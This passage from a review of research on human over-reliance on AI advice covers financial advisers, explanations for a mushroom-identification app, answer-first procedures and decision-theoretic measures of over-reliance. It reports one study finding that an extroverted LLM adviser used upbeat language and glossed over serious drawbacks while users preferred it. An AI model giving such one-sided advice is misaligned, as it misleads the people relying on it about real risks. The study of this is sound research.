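Of the 400 participants, 323 (81%) changed their portfolio after seeing the recommendation, and 95% of those moved towards it. Those who changed their portfolio made about half of the recommended change on average, a weight of advice of 0.51. The average is 0.41 when the people who changed nothing are included. Pass-through was 41% with the explanation and 32% without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

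No group got a second attempt without advice, so it is unclear how many people would have changed their portfolios anyway. But their changes followed the recommendation they had seen. When Choi and colleagues estimated how strongly each change was related to the two recommended portfolios, the coefficient was 0.369 for the one the person had seen and 0.001 for the one shown to other participants.

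A weight of advice of 0.41 among pension savers and a reversal rate of 58% in the drone experiments can't show that the savers trusted their adviser less, because the tasks offered different options. A pension saver can go halfway towards an AI's portfolio, while a person choosing between "enemy" and "ally" must either switch or hold out. Someone who gave their own view and the robot's equal weight would appear in the drone results as either a complete reversal or no change.

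Some participants probably underrated the AI's advice. After making their final choice, 27% believed that their first portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommended one, but this was true for only 3%. The people who were wrong about this moved about 14% of the way to the recommended portfolio, compared with 26% for everyone else. They changed their portfolios as much as the others did, but less of the change was toward the recommendation. Because Choi and colleagues asked the question only after the final choice, some people may have adopted the belief to justify ignoring the advice.

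#### Whether the savers were worse off

The experiment shows that people followed the advice, but not that following it harmed them. There was no correct portfolio, because someone who can afford a loss may reasonably take more risk than someone who can't. Which recommendation was more efficient also depends on the assumed correlation between the products' returns. The conservative portfolio has the better Sharpe ratio if the returns are uncorrelated, but the aggressive one does if each pair has a correlation of 0.2.

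Choi and colleagues split the sample at the median of starting efficiency. The Sharpe ratio rose by 0.079 in the lower half and fell by 0.038 in the upper half. These changes may not be due to the AI, because people with unusually good or bad portfolios tend to move towards the middle whenever they choose again. Without an unadvised group, nobody can tell whether the advice helped weak investors and harmed strong ones.

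The better reason for concern is that the advice wasn't tailored to the individual. The instructions told the models only that participants were between 35 and 55. Whether participants saw the aggressive or the conservative portfolio was a matter of chance, so a cautious 55-year-old could see the same aggressive portfolio as a 35-year-old who was happy to take risks. Moving 40% of the way towards it could be too much for one of them and too little for the other. The participants knew that the AI had used the product table, but there is no sign that they had given it any information about themselves.

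### Advisers that users could not tell apart

An AI that asks about a client's needs could avoid this problem, provided that it understands the answers. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested such advisers and asked users what they thought of them. The researchers recruited 64 people through a university, all with an interest in investing, and analysed results from 60. The adviser was Llama-3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, so the study provides little evidence about how good today's leading models are. It provides more evidence about whether people notice when an adviser is poor.

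Participants each played one of three fictional investors. They read a story of 150 to 200 words about their investor, such as a cautious person who wanted a steady income, and had to work out that person's preferences. In the first conversation, the adviser asked about these preferences. Participants then discussed four companies with the adviser, one at a time, and ranked them by how much they wanted to invest in each. Their rankings could be compared with one based on the scores of a financial expert, who had already rated each company from 0 to 3 by how many of the investor's three preferences it met.

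Spearman's rank correlation measured agreement. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With four companies and no ties, swapping the first two in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation to 0.8, and swapping the first and last lowers it to −0.8.

Each participant tried two advisers. One group of 29 compared an adviser that had no information about the investor with one that used the preferences it had recorded. Another group of 31 compared two advisers that both used the investor's preferences but had different personalities. The researchers had instructed one to be extroverted and agreeable, and the other to be conscientious and reserved.

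| Adviser | Agreement with expert | Agreement when preferences were mostly right | Agreement when they were not | Emotional trust (1–7) | Intention to use (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No preferences | 0.11 | – | – | 5.10 | 5.31 |
| Used preferences | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 | 5.24 | 5.48 |
| Conscientious | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 | 5.04 | 4.89 |
| Extroverted | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 | 5.15 | 5.46 |

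Participants ranked the companies significantly better when the adviser had recorded most of the investor's preferences correctly than when it knew nothing about the investor (0.48 against 0.11). Yet they rated the two advisers almost the same. Trust in their competence was identical, at 5.69 out of 7, and only the rating for providing financial knowledge differed clearly (5.97 against 5.52). In Lee and See's terms, trust had poor resolution, because it hardly changed when the adviser improved.

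In the second group, people were more willing to use the extroverted adviser again, although they ranked the companies less well with its help. When both advisers had recorded the preferences successfully, participants also reported more emotional trust in the extroverted one. It used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks. The conscientious adviser was more balanced but sounded less confident. Takayanagi and colleagues report no statistical test of the difference in ranking between these two advisers, so the evidence that people preferred the extroverted adviser is stronger than the evidence that its advice was worse.

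The negative numbers in the table are the most alarming result, because they suggest that when the adviser misunderstood an investor, that investor ended up preferring the wrong companies. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that the adviser actively steered people towards those companies. But the published averages imply that the −0.23 comes from only about seven of the 29 people, since 22 results averaging 0.48 and seven averaging −0.23 give the overall figure of 0.31.

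Participants' own misunderstandings may also explain those bad rankings. The adviser captured 70% of preferences on average, compared with 85% for a human expert. For the investor who liked taking risks and buying undervalued companies, it captured only 53%. The adviser caused some of these errors by recording preferences that the participant had not expressed. Others arose because participants confused growth stocks with value stocks, or companies that depend on the state of the economy with those that don't. A participant who misunderstood the fictional investor would give the adviser wrong information and might also rank the companies badly without any advice.

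The study therefore shows more about trust than about reliance. Participants could not reliably tell a better adviser from a worse one, which leaves them exposed to bad advice. But the researchers did not collect rankings before the conversations, so it is unclear whether the adviser led people away from suitable companies or merely failed to correct mistakes they had already made.

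## Identifying food: wrong AI labels and whether explanations help

Participants in the study by Takayanagi and colleagues trusted a poor financial adviser about as much as a better one. They might have noticed the difference if they had seen what each adviser based its recommendations on. Explainable AI (XAI) methods aim to provide this kind of information by showing why an AI system gave a particular answer. Computer scientists and psychologists at Johannes Kepler University Linz in Austria tested XAI on mushroom identification, where following a wrong label can kill. People made better decisions with explanations than without them, which supports the view that better design can correct over-reliance. But the benefit depended on the kind of explanation and on whether it exposed a mistake.

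### A mushroom hunt with an app

*Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, the group's overview, describes three experiments with the same basic task. Participants imagined collecting mushrooms for a stew with the help of a fictitious phone app called Forestly. They saw a photograph of each mushroom and the app's result, and said whether they thought the mushroom was edible and whether they would pick it. The researchers asked both questions because people might be more careful about picking a mushroom than about giving an opinion on it.

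The app showed a ranked list of species that the mushroom might be. Each species had a percentage and a note on whether it is edible, and the app combined these into an overall edibility score. The results came from a real image classifier, a common type of neural network called ResNet-50. To get the percentages, the researchers ran the network with random parts switched off, so a species scored highly if it stayed near the top whichever parts were off.

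The wrong labels were therefore genuine mistakes, whereas the robot's advice in the drone experiments was random. But the researchers chose the set from hundreds of images and deliberately included right and wrong labels and species with known look-alikes. The share of wrong labels reflects that choice, so an app might be wrong more or less often in a real forest. It also couldn't use smell and texture, which pickers need for a reliable identification.

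Every group used the app, and nobody answered before seeing its result. The experiments can therefore show whether explanations improved people's decisions, but not whether people would have done better without the app. They also provide no reversal rate to compare with the drone students' 58%.

### Explanations helped, but a lesson about AI did not

Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, tested two remedies on 410 people, who each judged 15 photographs online. One was a short lesson on how the AI worked in general, and the other explained each result with a heat map and some similar photographs. Some people received both remedies, some one, and some neither, so the researchers could estimate each remedy's effect separately.

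People who saw explanations made more correct decisions, and their trust matched the app's reliability better. Neither the lesson nor greater knowledge of mushrooms or AI made a detectable difference. The researchers measured knowledge with tests, and mycologists helped write the one on mushrooms.

A likely reason is that general knowledge doesn't help people identify which labels are wrong. A person who has learned that image classifiers make mistakes can become more suspicious of all 15 labels, but then they reject correct ones too. To do better, they need evidence of whether a particular label is wrong, which an explanation of that result can provide.

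The group then repeated the experiment at Ars Electronica, an arts and technology festival in Linz. Visitors walked through an indoor forest of potted plants and tree branches, with recorded birdsong and the smell of fir and pine. They searched for model mushrooms and scanned a code on each one with a tablet, which showed a photograph and the app's result. The game ended after ten mushrooms. Of 466 visitors, 328 provided usable data, because some had played together and others had run out of time.

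In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making*, Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023) report that visitors who saw explanations again made more correct decisions about edibility and picking. This time the explanations had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the app. People can evidently use an explanation to tell correct labels from wrong ones without changing how much they say they trust the app overall.

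The festival result makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke, because the people and the setting were very different. But the researchers reused ten mushroom items from the earlier material, choosing those that had produced the most varied answers in a pilot study. If the explanations for those photographs were unusually helpful, they would have improved the results in both experiments.

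### Why a correct decision may not be a safe one

A score based on the number of correct decisions can't show whether people are safe, because it treats all mistakes alike. Someone who leaves an edible mushroom in the forest only misses a meal, but the score counts that the same as picking a poisonous one, which could kill them.

Some invented values make the difference clear. Suppose that one mushroom makes a meal worth $20 to someone, and that a poisoning would cost them $1,980 in treatment, lost work and misery. Leaving the mushroom costs nothing and gains nothing. If *p* is the probability that the mushroom is poisonous, eating it is worth on average

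20(1 − *p*) − 1,980*p* = 20 − 2,000*p*

This is positive only if *p* is below 1%. In general, if the value of the meal is *V* and the harm from poisoning is *L*, one should not eat the mushroom when the probability of poison is above *V*/(*V* + *L*).

Now suppose that 200 out of every 1,000 mushrooms are poisonous, and that an app labels 95% of the 1,000 correctly. It makes 50 mistakes, and the danger depends on which mushrooms it gets wrong:

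| Where the 50 mistakes fall | Labelled edible | Of these, poisonous | Risk | Average value of eating one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All on edible mushrooms | 750 | 0 | 0% | $20 |
| 5% of each kind | 770 | 10 | 1.3% | −$6 |
| All on poisonous mushrooms | 850 | 50 | 5.9% | −$98 |

An app that is right 95% of the time about each kind of mushroom is unsafe to follow when it labels one edible. If a stew contains ten mushrooms the app labeled edible, there is about a 12% chance that at least one is poisonous.

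In the middle row, the app calls 230 mushrooms poisonous and is wrong about 40 of them, or 17%. A person should still follow this label, because leaving an edible mushroom costs only $20. They should ignore the "edible" label, even though it is wrong only 1.3% of the time. Under these values the app is useless, since someone without it should leave every mushroom anyway.

The invented poisoning was mild, but about 30 grams of death cap is enough to kill a person. If the loss is $1 million instead of $1,980, the threshold falls to about one in 50,000. To meet that threshold with the same mix of mushrooms, the app could mistake at most about one in 13,000 poisonous mushrooms for edible.

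### Heat maps, similar photographs and named features

The first two experiments combined two kinds of explanation, so they could not show which one had helped. Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues therefore gave 501 people an online version of the game with ten mushrooms (*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, 2024). A control group saw only the app's usual result, and each of the other three groups also saw one kind of explanation.

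The first kind of explanation was a heat map made with a method called Grad-CAM, which estimates how much each region of the photograph contributed to the network's result and highlights the most important ones. If the highlighted region is the leaves behind the mushroom, something has probably gone wrong. If it is the mushroom, the user still doesn't know which of its features affected the result.

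The second kind showed nearest neighbours, the training photographs whose representations in the network are most similar to that of the new photograph. If a user sees three photographs of a species with a ring around its stem, but the mushroom at hand has no ring, the user has a reason to doubt the label.

The third was based on network dissection. Some parts of an image network respond strongly to particular visual features, and researchers can identify those features by checking what each part responds to. The app highlighted the regions of the image where the most important of these parts had responded, and named the feature. The Linz group hoped this would improve on the heat map, because most festival visitors who had seen both original explanations said they had looked mainly at the similar photographs.

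Those visitors seem to have chosen well, since similar photographs improved decisions the most. Humer and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM may be less useful to ordinary users than many expect. Similar photographs may help more because people can check them for themselves, whereas a heat map gives them information about the network and they still have to work out what that implies about the mushroom.

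### When explanations expose a mistake and when they hide it

While choosing the photographs, the researchers noticed that some explanations were reassuring and others raised doubts. They sorted the explanations accordingly and included some of each. This gives four combinations:

| | Label is right | Label is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation is reassuring | Supports accepting a right label | Hides the mistake |
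| Explanation raises doubts | Encourages rejecting a right label | Exposes the mistake |

Humer and colleagues found that explanations seemed to help most when they reassured people about right labels or raised doubts about wrong ones. People who saw the similar photographs did much better than the other groups on two mushrooms for which the photographs gave them reason to doubt a wrong label.

A user doesn't know whether the AI's label is right, so a reassuring explanation is useful only if right labels get one more often than wrong labels do. *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) discusses the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation may make people trust wrong advice.

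Suppose an app labels 100 mushrooms edible, and 20 of them are poisonous. Informative explanations lead users to doubt the label on 12 of the 20 poisonous mushrooms and eight of the 80 edible ones. Uninformative explanations also lead users to doubt 20 labels, but at the same rate for both kinds, so they doubt the label on four poisonous mushrooms and 16 edible ones.

| What the person does | Mushrooms eaten | Poisonous ones eaten | Correct decisions |
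| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eats everything labelled edible | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Leaves those with doubtful explanations (informative) | 80 | 8 | 84 |
| Leaves those with doubtful explanations (uninformative) | 80 | 16 | 68 |
| Eats nothing | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The only person who is safe has the worst score. The informative explanations raise the score by only four points but prevent 12 of the 20 poisonings. Each mushroom the person eats still carries a 10% risk, ten times the threshold in the earlier example. The uninformative explanations prevent a few poisonings but lower the score.

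For the same reason, the size of the benefit in the Linz experiments depends partly on the mix of photographs. If the mix had included more wrong labels with reassuring explanations, the average benefit could have shrunk or turned into harm. To know what would happen with a real app, researchers would need a random sample of its results, including the explanations that go with its most dangerous mistakes.

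### The average effect across other tasks

Explanations have helped much less on average in other experiments. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles, all involving tasks where people chose between categories. People who saw an AI's answer with an explanation did better than people who saw only the answer, by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, someone picked at random from the group with explanations would beat someone from the other group about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

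People with an AI and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no AI, which means a random person from the first group would outperform a random person from the second about 64% of the time. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the AI's answers. The effect of explanations was also smallest in studies with a low risk of bias, where it was 0.05 and not statistically significant, compared with 0.28 in studies with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect of explanations was 0.07, and its confidence interval included zero.

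Haag found no clear difference between types of explanation. Those that show which parts of the input mattered, such as heat maps, had an average effect of 0.11, compared with 0.07 for explanations by example. So the success of similar photographs with mushrooms doesn't justify using examples everywhere. Haag argues that an explanation has to fit the thinking a task requires. Comparing examples is close to what a mushroom picker already does, but it would be much less natural for someone judging a loan application. Haag also cites an investment task by Bauer and colleagues, in which explanations changed how people weighed the information and sometimes made their decisions worse.

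These averages measure accuracy, so they could hide a change in over-reliance. If an explanation leads people to reject five more wrong labels and five more right ones, their accuracy stays the same. That result would be much better for someone deciding what to eat, though it may be no improvement for a loan officer.

### Blame after a poisoning

An explanation may also change who seems responsible when something goes wrong. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) used the two online experiments to study this. After the mushroom task, participants imagined that they had followed the AI's recommendation and given the mushroom to a friend, who became ill. They rated how much blame each party deserved, from 1 (none) to 7 (the maximum).

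In the first experiment, people who had seen explanations blamed the AI less than people who had not (3.72 against 4.15 on average), but they did not blame themselves significantly more (5.53 against 5.34). The self-blame result is some evidence against the interpretation that people without explanations used the AI as a scapegoat, and that this was harder for people who had been given a chance to spot the mistake. If that were right, one would expect people who had seen explanations to blame themselves more.

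The second experiment did not reproduce the difference. None of the three kinds of explanation significantly changed how much people blamed the AI or themselves. Across all 501 people, the average blame ratings were 4.74 for themselves, 4.63 for the AI, 4.27 for its developers and 3.70 for the friend who ate the mushroom. People who blamed the AI more did not blame themselves less, which also counts against the scapegoat theory. They tended to blame the developers more.

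People blamed themselves somewhat more if they thought they could have recognised the mistake, although the correlation was weak (0.17). This matters when explanations are used as a safeguard, because if an app's maker can point to a heat map that the user ignored, the user may look careless even if few people could have interpreted it. The study does not show that this happens, and the first experiment gives only a hint of it. Participants only imagined poisoning a friend, and some pointed out that they could have asked an expert to check the mushroom.

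### Making people think before they see the advice

An explanation only works if people think about it. Buçinca and colleagues proposed having people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, which is one example of what they call cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), they tested this in a task on planning healthy meals, along with making people wait for the suggestion and letting them choose whether to see it. Answering first reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but it also made people trust the AI less.

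Five years later, Spillner and colleagues got a different result in their task about students who might drop out. They analysed data from 298 participants, who either saw the AI's prediction at once or gave their own answer first. Half of each group also saw an explanation that listed the three facts most in line with the prediction. Answering first multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 1.6.

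The published averages give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Over both groups, people agreed with the AI in 73.3% of cases and were right in 73%. Since the AI was right about 11 of the 15 students, they must have accepted about 82% of its right predictions and half of its wrong ones. People who answered first were wrong in 33% of their first answers, and they switched in 34.7% of disagreements. If the same rates applied to the four students the AI got wrong, then:

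- 33% of answers were mistakes that people had already made alone;
- another 23% (34.7% of the remaining 67%) were switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one;
- people who answered first therefore accepted about 56% of wrong predictions;
- people who saw the prediction at once must have accepted about 45%, for the overall figure to be half.

These estimates fit the reported odds. The measure of over-reliance includes mistakes people would have made without any AI, and these made up more than half of the total among people who answered first. They can't explain why answering first increased over-reliance, because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so about as many people in the other group would have made the same mistakes alone. The AI seems to have added about 12 points of error when people saw its prediction immediately and 23 points when they had answered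 first.

The main differences between the two studies are these:

| | Buçinca and colleagues | Spillner and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Planning healthy meals | Predicting whether students graduate |
| Comparison group | Saw advice at once, with an explanation | Saw advice at once, with or without an explanation |
| Effect of answering first on over-reliance | Lower | Higher |
| Effect on reported trust | Lower | None overall |

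The comparison group doesn't explain this either, because Spillner's study included people who saw the advice immediately, with an explanation, and they too over-relied less than people who answered before seeing the advice.

The task is a more likely explanation. People planning a meal can check a suggestion against what they know about the ingredients, whereas people given a student's grades, fees and family background can't work out whether the student graduated, however long they think. Thinking first may help people who can reach a firm answer that way. For others, it may mainly show them how unsure they are and make them more open to a second opinion. Spillner and colleagues similarly suggest that people who had spent time on a first answer became more open to the AI's. The drone participants fit this pattern, since they answered first, had little information, and deferred to the AI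 in most disagreements.

The result may also depend partly on which predictions happened to be wrong. Everyone in Spillner's study saw the same 15 students and the same four errors, so one unusual case among those four could affect the result considerably. Lack of effort is a less likely cause. Participants who didn't care would probably have kept their first answer in the group that answered first and accepted the AI's prediction in the other group, which would have made answering first look better than it was.

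Spillner and colleagues discuss two earlier comparisons, which are inconclusive. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found that veterinary radiologists were less likely to agree with an AI if they had answered first. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) found that people performed better when they answered first than when they saw the advice immediately with an explanation. Spillner and colleagues suggest that such an improvement could come from people agreeing more with an AI that outperforms them. That might explain Green and Chen's result, but it doesn't fit the radiologists, who agreed less.

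The order of decisions also affected how people responded to explanations. Among people who saw explanations, those who answered first reported more trust in the AI than those who saw its prediction at once (3.34 against 3.09 out of 5). Without explanations, trust was nearly the same in both groups (3.20 against 3.25). Explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance, whichever order people followed. Participants in the Linz experiments always saw the label at once, so the results may not hold for an app that asks users to identify the mushroom first.

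Spillner and colleagues recommend testing procedures with experts, a real AI and stakes that people can feel, such as payment for good performance. They also suggest that software might ask for a first answer only when the AI's confidence is low. This would save time, since people who answered first took about 16 minutes to complete the study instead of 14. But it would not prevent errors when the AI is confident and wrong, and the Linz app sometimes gave its top species a probability of 100%.

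## The objection that following the advice was reasonable

A person can have good reasons for following advice that turns out to be wrong. A driver who asks a local for directions and ends up in the wrong village still made a sensible choice. The drone participants may have done the same, since nobody had told them that the robot's advice was random. Yet designers who add explanations to an AI's answers, or who make people answer before seeing them, assume that people who follow wrong advice have used it badly.

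The argument that they over-trusted the robot has four steps:

1. When the robot contradicted participants, they usually switched to its answer.
2. The robot's answers were no better than chance.
3. Participants had reason to know this.
4. Therefore, they trusted the robot too much.

The dispute is about whether participants had reason to know that the answers were worthless, not about the switching rates (58% among students and 67% online) or the fact that the answers were random.

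In one sense, people can over-trust an adviser even when following the advice is reasonable. A patient who believes a fake doctor with a convincing diploma has done nothing foolish, but still trusts him more than his ability warrants. The drone participants over-trusted the robot in this sense, even if they had good reason to trust it. But Holbrook and colleagues also describe them as "dramatically disposed to overtrust and defer to unreliable AI". The experiment supports that claim about people's disposition only if a sensible person with the same information would have behaved differently.

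Irlenbusch's definition reflects this by counting people as over-relying only if they had evidence that the AI was deficient. The traditional count that Raees and Papangelis describe has no such condition, so it can classify the best available choice as over-reliance. Suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time, a person alone is right 70% of the time, and the person can't tell which recommendations are wrong. The person does best by always following the adviser, but this means accepting all its mistakes, so their over-reliance rate is 100%.

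### When switching is the better bet

Let *h* be the chance that a person is right alone, and *a* the chance that the adviser is right. If there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. If their errors are independent, the two kinds of disagreement have these probabilities:

- the adviser is right and the person is wrong: *a*(1 − *h*)
- the person is right and the adviser is wrong: *h*(1 − *a*)

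The chance that the adviser is right, given that they disagree, is therefore

*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

This is more than half when *a*(1 − *h*) is greater than *h*(1 − *a*). Multiplying out gives *a* − *ah* > *h* − *ah*, or *a* > *h*. So a person who wants to be right as often as possible should switch exactly when the adviser is more accurate than they are. This holds even if the errors are not independent, because the cases where both are right add equally to *a* and *h*. Independence only affects how likely the adviser is to be right when the two disagree.

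The students' first answers were right 72% of the time. If the robot is right 50% of the time, the chance that it is right when it disagrees with a student is 0.14/(0.14 + 0.36), or 28%. If it is right 90% of the time, the chance is 0.252/(0.252 + 0.072), or 78%. Without feedback, a student would find it hard to tell these two robots apart.

The 72% is an average over easy and hard trials. On any one trial, what matters is how likely that particular answer is to be right. The table shows the chance that the adviser is right when it disagrees:

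| Adviser's accuracy | Person is guessing (50%) | Person is 72% likely to be right | Person is 90% likely to be right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 28% | 10% |
| 72% | 72% | 50% | 22% |
| 80% | 80% | 61% | 31% |
| 90% | 90% | 78% | 50% |

Someone who is guessing between two options should follow any adviser that is right more than half the time, but someone who is 90% likely to be right should keep their own answer when an adviser that is right 80% of the time disagrees.

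A person can switch on some trials and keep their own answer on others without changing their opinion of the adviser. Suppose a student remembers half of the symbols almost perfectly (94%) and guesses the rest, for an average of 72%, and believes that the robot is right 80% of the time. When the robot disagrees, the student should switch if they were guessing and otherwise keep their answer. With a random robot, this gives a reversal rate of 50% but does not lower the student's accuracy on average, because they only swap one guess for another. The real students lost 18 points of accuracy when the robot disagreed, so they must also have given up answers that they partly remembered.

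### What participants would have had to believe

By the earlier estimates for Experiment 1, 66% of the answers students gave up were right (38 out of 58), compared with 81% of those they kept (34 out of 42). So a student who thought the robot was right about 75% of the time would have had reason, on average, to give up the first group and keep the second.

Participants in Experiment 2 rated the robot as more capable than themselves (3.78 against 2.85 out of 5), which suggests a belief of this kind, although Holbrook and colleagues did not ask for the robot's accuracy as a percentage. Participants also switched more the more capable they thought the robot was compared with themselves. By the switching rule, someone who believes the robot is better than they are should switch unless they feel unusually sure. Participants may therefore have been wrong about the robot but reasonable to switch,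 given what they believed. However, they gave the ratings after the task, so the ratings are only weak evidence for this.

People can also misjudge their own ability. *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, an experiment published in *Management Science*, found that among people of equal ability, those who judged their ability accurately gained more from an AI's help. Participants in the drone experiment gave themselves low ratings, which suggests that some of their apparent over-trust in the robot may have been a lack of self-confidence.

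*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who makes the best choice given what they believe, but thinks an AI succeeds 70% of the time when the true figure is 65%. This worker can over-rely on the AI without making any other mistake.

### What the robot's behaviour should have told them

Holbrook and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They point out that the robot had introduced itself as fallible and disagreed with participants half the time, so people could have concluded that it was faulty and ignored it.

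The robot admitted that it could make mistakes, but a robot that is right 95% of the time could honestly say the same. It also falsely said it was programmed to process this sort of image, and the researchers introduced it as a partner that would help. Someone who believed all this would expect its advice to be imperfect but much better than chance. Irlenbusch, an economist, includes studies from neighbouring fields in his survey only if they meet standards such as not deceiving participants. The drone experiment shows one reason for that standard, because the researchers themselves encouraged the belief that misled people.

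The disagreements were more informative. The chance of a disagreement is *a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*), which gives these expected numbers over 12 trials:

| Person's accuracy | Robot's accuracy | Expected disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 72% | 50% | 6.0 |
| 72% | 72% | 4.8 |
| 72% | 90% | 3.9 |
| 55% | 90% | 5.5 |
| 50% | 90% | 6.0 |

The participants saw six disagreements in 12 trials. For someone who is right 72% of the time, the chance of exactly six is 23% if the robot answers at random and 10% if it is right 90% of the time. This is weak evidence against the robot. Suppose a student starts out 80% sure that the robot is right 90% of the time, and otherwise thinks it is random, so they expect it to be right 82% of the time. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, lowers that figure to 76% after all 12 trials, when the task is over. The student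 should still think that the robot is slightly more accurate than they are.

The number of disagreements doesn't show who is at fault either. An excellent robot and a participant who was guessing would also be expected to disagree six times, as the last row of the table shows. A participant who already doubted their own memory could take the disagreements as confirmation.

The reply works better for people who remembered a few symbols clearly. If a student is 95% sure of an answer, a random robot has a 50% chance of contradicting it, and a robot that is right 90% of the time has a 14% chance. One such contradiction is stronger evidence that the robot is random than the count of six in 12. Two should lower the student's estimate of the robot's accuracy from 82% to about 60%, and the student should then stop switching except when close to guessing. Participants' average confidence was about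 55 out of 100, so many may never have seen the robot contradict an answer they were sure of. The public data could show whether those who did became less willing to switch.

People may also be slow to learn from such evidence. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compared participants' changing beliefs about an AI's accuracy with Bayes' rule and found that the beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule requires. This failing would make people slow to abandon a bad opinion of an AI as well as a good one.

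### Whether experiments create the over-reliance they find

A second objection is that the 58% depends on how hard the task was. Holbrook and colleagues pilot-tested the photographs so that people would feel neither very certain nor completely unsure, since people who were certain would have had no reason to defer. This was sensible for a study of uncertainty, but clearer photographs would presumably have lowered the figure.

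Long experiments may also make people careless. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) list studies that found over-reliance after giving each participant between 20 and 50 similar tasks. To test whether the number of tasks matters, they had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options, with an AI's prediction shown above the text. One prediction in every block of five was wrong. In the group that did everything in one session, the share of people who accepted the wrong prediction rose by about 13 percentage points over the ten blocks, based on a line fitted to the results. People also spent less time on each biography as they went on.

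Another group did one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. If tiredness caused the rise, these people should have over-relied less, but one analysis found that they over-relied more, and another found no significant difference. They complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may not have made the work less tiring. Zhang and colleagues leave the cause open and mention that people may come to trust an AI as they use it. That would not always be a mistake, because the AI was right four times out of five, and anyone who checked its early predictions against the biographies had some reason to check the later ones less carefully.

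The length of the series can't explain all the findings, because the drone task had only 12 trials and investors in the money game received advice in only one round.

Experimenters who supply an adviser also imply that it is useful. A participant who meets a life-size talking robot in a university laboratory may reasonably assume that nobody would go to so much trouble to provide random answers. This could explain much of the trust in the drone experiments, but the same problem can also arise at work. An employer who buys a program and puts it on every desk also implies that it is useful, and the staff may know as little as the students about how well anyone has tested it.

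### Measuring people against a rational decision-maker

Economists and computer scientists have tried to settle such disputes by calculating what a rational person would do with the same information. Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue that researchers can call participants' decisions biased only if they gave participants enough information to work out the best choice (*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, 2024).

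One analysis of 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions found that only ten gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment. The drone study was not among the 39, but it would fail the same test, because participants knew neither their own accuracy nor the robot's. By this standard, the study can show that the robot's advice changed people's decisions and made them less accurate, but not that people decided badly.

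Hullman and colleagues divide decision-making failures into four kinds: starting with the wrong beliefs, misreading the information, revising beliefs badly, and choosing badly given one's beliefs. The losses of participants in the drone study could have come entirely from wrong starting beliefs.

Their standard is strict, and an experiment that meets it may miss what Holbrook and colleagues wanted to study. People often have to decide without knowing how accurate an adviser is, and telling participants the accuracy would remove that difficulty. Hullman and colleagues answer that if participants aren't told, the experiment partly tests whether their prior beliefs happen to match the researchers' choices. That test is especially hard when the advice is random, because anyone who expects advice to be better than nothing will fail it.

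*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines over-reliance as reversing decisions more often than a rational decision-maker who knows how often the person and the AI are right. Someone who knew that the drone robot's advice was random would almost never switch, so by this definition 58% is far too high. But the participants lacked this information, so the comparison measures how far they were from the best possible result and doesn't establish whether they were unreasonable.

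The method is more useful for measuring the harm from over-reliance. Guo and colleagues separate the loss from following an AI too often from the loss from following it in the wrong cases. They reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. People followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but this caused little of their loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so persuading them to trust it less overall would hardly have helped.

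#### An AI that was better than the people it advised

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) told some participants how accurate the AI was, which the drone participants didn't know. (A DGP is a data-generating process, here how the AI arrives at its recommendations.) The 377 participants each saw 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that the person was over 21. A real AI then recommended "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and they could revise the probability. Money depended on their answers. Half were told that the AI was right about 83% of the time for people over 21 and 70% for people under 21. The others knew nothing about its accuracy.

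Participants' first answers were on the right side of 50% in 61.8% of cases, and their final answers in 66.2%. The AI was right 76.3% of the time, so participants' accuracy would have improved about three times as much if they had always followed it.

For people who knew the AI's accuracy, one can calculate how far they should have moved. A recommendation of "over 21" is 0.83/0.30, or about 2.8, times as likely for someone over 21 as for someone under 21. A recommendation of "under 21" is 0.70/0.17, or about 4.1, times as likely for someone under 21. Bayes' rule then gives the last column, where all the probabilities are that the person is over 21:

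| First answer | AI's recommendation | Average final answer | Bayes' rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% | over 21 | 31.8% | 7% |
| about 45% | over 21 | about 53% | 69% |
| about 55% | under 21 | about 47% | 23% |
| 97.6% | under 21 | 77.6% | 91% |

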